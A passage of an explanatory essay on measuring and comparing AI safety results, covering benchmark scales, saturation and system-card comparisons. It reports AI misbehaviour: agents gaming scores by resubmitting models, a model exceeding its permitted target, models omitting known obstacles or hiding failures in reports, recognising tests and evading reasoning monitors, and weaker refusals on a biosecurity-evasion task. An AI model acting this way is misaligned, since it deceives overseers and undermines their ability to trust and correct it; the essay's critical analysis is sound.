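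The baseline for a z-score is therefore whichever group of models is being compared. Using z-scores assumes that one standard deviation of that group is worth the same on every test. Using ranks assumes that moving up one place is always worth the same, however small the difference in scores. If test X had 200 prompts, A's lead over C would be four prompts, well within the noise, but it would still count as two places.

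#### A common scale for models and tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. They assume that a model with capability C gets the following score on a benchmark with difficulty D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is an S-shaped curve. The score is 50% when the model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how quickly it rises from there. The curve flattens near 0% and 100%, where a benchmark is too hard or too easy to separate models. Rearranging the formula gives

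ln[score / (1 − score)] = α(C − D)

so a change in capability is the change in log-odds divided by α. On one benchmark, a rise from 90% to 95% therefore counts for nearly four times as much as a rise from 50% to 55%.

A major advantage of the method is that it doesn't require testing every model on the same benchmarks. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks.

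The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its α to 1. To make scores easier to interpret, they suggest comparing them with the gap between two familiar models. For example, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high setting, scores 2.65, so the reasoning model o1-mini, at 2.16, is about halfway between them.

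The basic formula assumes scores start at 0% rather than at chance level. It also assumes one number can describe a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is not true. In their results, several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

A single number would probably suit safety even less. In EMERGE, fine-tuning on good answers made models less deceptive on average but left sycophancy and abusive content almost unchanged. A common safety scale would reduce this result to a small overall improvement and hide which behaviour had improved.

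### Automated researchers and a combined score

The choice of combined score matters more when someone trains models to raise it. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a project from Anthropic's fellows programme, used AI agents to search for training methods that reduce ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed methods, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes with each, and used the scores to plan the next attempt.

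Three to five benchmarks measured each problem. The baseline on every benchmark was the instruction-tuned target model before the agents trained it. Chen and colleagues converted each score into the share of headroom closed, then combined the shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies k numbers together and takes the k-th root. If a method closes 90% of the headroom on two benchmarks and none on a third, its average is 60% but its geometric mean is zero. The agents therefore couldn't succeed by improving only on the easy benchmarks.

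This protection makes the combined score very sensitive to the weakest result. With shares of 81%, 81% and 1%, the geometric mean is 19%. If the last share rises to 4%, the mean jumps to 30%. The benchmarks had about 200 examples each on average, so for a model that starts near 50%, sampling error alone moves a share of headroom by about 7 points. (These examples are invented, apart from the number of test items.)

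The share of the headroom that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of success. It was 40% for hallucination and 82% for deception. Chen and colleagues show steady progress on all ten problems, but readers cannot tell from these percentages which problem is easiest to fix, because the tests differ and the agents worked on five different target models. Headroom is also calculated as if a perfect score were possible. If errors in a benchmark's answers limited scores to 90%, a rise from 60% to 84% would be 60% of the headroom but 80% of the largest possible gain.

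For all ten problems, the top method beat the untrained model both on the benchmarks the agents could optimise and on a further benchmark they never saw. This is good evidence that the agents found real changes in behaviour. But separating the effect of a method from that of any 30 minutes of fine-tuning would need a matched control.

#### The limit on capability loss

An evaluator also tested each trained model on general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and instruction following (IFEval). It rejected a method if the trained model's 95% interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the untrained model's. With only 200 to 300 questions per test, a method could lower a score by roughly 11 to 13 points and still pass.

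The winning methods mostly kept their scores on MMLU and GSM8K, so a rise in general capability can't explain their safety gains. But IFEval scores fell for all ten, and five of them lost 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues accept that their check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged".

The same data would have allowed a stronger check. Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the scores is statistically significant. If the two standard errors are equal, a direct test of the difference requires a gap only 1/√2 times as large as the one needed to keep the intervals from overlapping, or about 8 to 9 points here. By this calculation, which is not in the paper, all five of the larger losses would probably be significant. A paired test on the same questions would be even more sensitive.

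#### Comparing the agents with people

For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had published on one of the ten problems. The researchers had up to eight hours, and their ideas covered seven of the problems. Chen and colleagues implemented each idea, ran it with three random seeds, and compared the best human idea for each problem with the agents' best method. The agents' method did better on all seven problems, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the best human idea.

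The comparison favoured the agents in several ways. They could try again after seeing their results, while the researchers could not revise the ideas they submitted. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts per problem, against about four human ideas. If all the methods were equally good, the best of 150 would score about 2.6 standard errors too high by luck, and the best of four about 1.0. For three of the seven problems, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, they needed 8.6 hours to beat the human ideas. Chen and colleagues read the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct comparison.

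Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. One of these reruns reached the top three for its problem.

The study includes a better controlled comparison of runs with and without human direction. Thirty runs began with a researcher's idea, and in another thirty the agents chose their own direction. Both groups had the same problems and target models, and they performed about equally well. Agents in both groups had first read the same published research, so the result is about who chooses the direction, not the value of human ideas in general.

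In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 looked for training data to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the released model. Chen and colleagues contrast this with the roughly 300,000 preference pairs that another developer used for the open model Tülu 3. But the starting points differed. The early Opus checkpoint had already had some training on alignment data, so the 2,400 examples cover only the last step of its safety training. Claude Sonnet 5 also used the same kind of audit to choose the best of over 50 attempts, while Anthropic's production training had to serve many other aims.

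### Tests that no longer separate the leaders

Comparisons between developers need tests on which their models still get different scores. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29, including 14 rated very high. The paper counts a benchmark as saturated when the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone has reached, which may be well below 100%.

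Their index starts with the gap between the best model and the fifth best. They divide it by the standard error of the difference to get R, and the saturation index is

S = e^(−R²)

S is 1 if the top five models have the same score, and it approaches 0 as the gap between their scores grows larger than the noise. Saturation is classed as high if S is at least 0.7, and very high if it is at least 0.9.

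The count of 29 depends heavily on one setting. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as if a test with n questions had only √n. Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth best 93% on 400 questions. Treating the test as 20 questions gives an index of 0.93, which they class as very high saturation. Using all 400 gives 0.24, which they class as low. When they used the full question counts on their real data, the order of the benchmarks stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same category. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that about half of the benchmarks are saturated.

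Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, though the trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, which makes sense because a larger test can detect smaller differences. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions.

Developers also tend to stop reporting saturated tests. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) finds that a group of known saturated benchmarks appears less often in recent reports on leading models. Dropping a test that has become too easy is reasonable, but readers can't compare a new model with one from two years earlier if the two reports have no test in common.

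Akhtar and colleagues recommend publishing confidence intervals and the spread of scores among the leading systems. Few researchers publish confidence intervals, according to the review of benchmark articles that Ulurmak and Kurban cite, so readers usually have to judge for themselves whether a lead of one or two points is meaningful.

### A new release against its predecessor

A system card is a developer's report on the tests it ran before releasing a model. It usually compares the new model with the previous release, which is a natural baseline for customers deciding whether to upgrade. The difference in results reflects everything that changed between the two products, from pretraining data to safety filters, so it rarely shows which change was responsible.

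Many of these scores are already near the end of the scale. In the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimates that 99.9534% of the model's outputs will not violate its harassment policy, which leaves about one violation in 2,146 outputs. If the next model reached 99.97%, the share of safe outputs would rise by less than 0.02 percentage points, but violations would fall by 36%. The estimate can't be compared with AILuminate's 0.1% limit for an Excellent rating, because it describes ordinary conversations with an earlier model rather than prompts chosen to be hazardous.

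In other comparisons, the observed failure rate has fallen to zero. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. This is a very large improvement, but a zero result still leaves uncertainty. If a model fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for p of about 3/n, or 3% after 100 cases and 0.3% after 1,000. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a note that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

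#### What "about the same" leaves out

OpenAI next released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model called Sol. The main alignment finding in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, was that both models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work (as quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026).

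Calling two models "similar" doesn't tell readers how safe either one is. Both could fail 1% of the time or 30%, and Mowshowitz considered GPT-6 Astra "pretty misaligned" to begin with. Models can also be similar overall when some behaviors have improved and others have worsened. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests the new models more often failed to mention a problem that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. An average over those tests could show no change.

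Ratios also need to be reported with the underlying rates. *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) relays a news report that the model is "twice as likely" to hide coding failures, and points out that the headline doesn't name the comparison model. Even if it named the right model, "twice as likely" could mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 30% to 60%.

Finding no clear difference may only mean that the test was small. Suppose two models each behave well on about 90% of 400 prompts. Without pairing, a difference of less than about 4 points would not be statistically significant. To show that the models are equivalent, a developer has to choose in advance the largest difference that would not matter, then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within that margin in either direction. For a margin of 2 points, this takes about 1,700 prompts even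 if the two measured scores are identical.

The models may also respond to the test differently. According to the card's summary, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, equal scores could hide worse behaviour in ordinary use. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading and the challenge grows as models improve. That is plausible, but the scores alone can't establish it. A developer could check whether equal scores hide worse behaviour by testing both models on realistic tasks that neither seems to recognise as a test.

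SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), which describes an outside test of the model, shows how much the choice of safeguards can affect a safety comparison. It covers versions that use the same model checkpoint with different safeguards. The versions with full production safeguards always refused to help with SecureBio's task on evading biological screening. With the external filters switched off, an early version rarely refused, unlike earlier pre-release models such as GPT-6 Astra. A comparison of the complete products would have found no change, because the filters hid the fact that the underlying model had become less safe. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the task even without those filters.

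Small losses can also build up unnoticed when developers compare each release only with its predecessor. If five successive releases each lost 2 points on the 400-prompt test, the developer could truthfully report no significant change in every system card, yet the last model would score 10 points lower than the model that preceded all five. Developers can guard against this by keeping one older model as a fixed baseline and running it on each new set of tests alongside the latest release.
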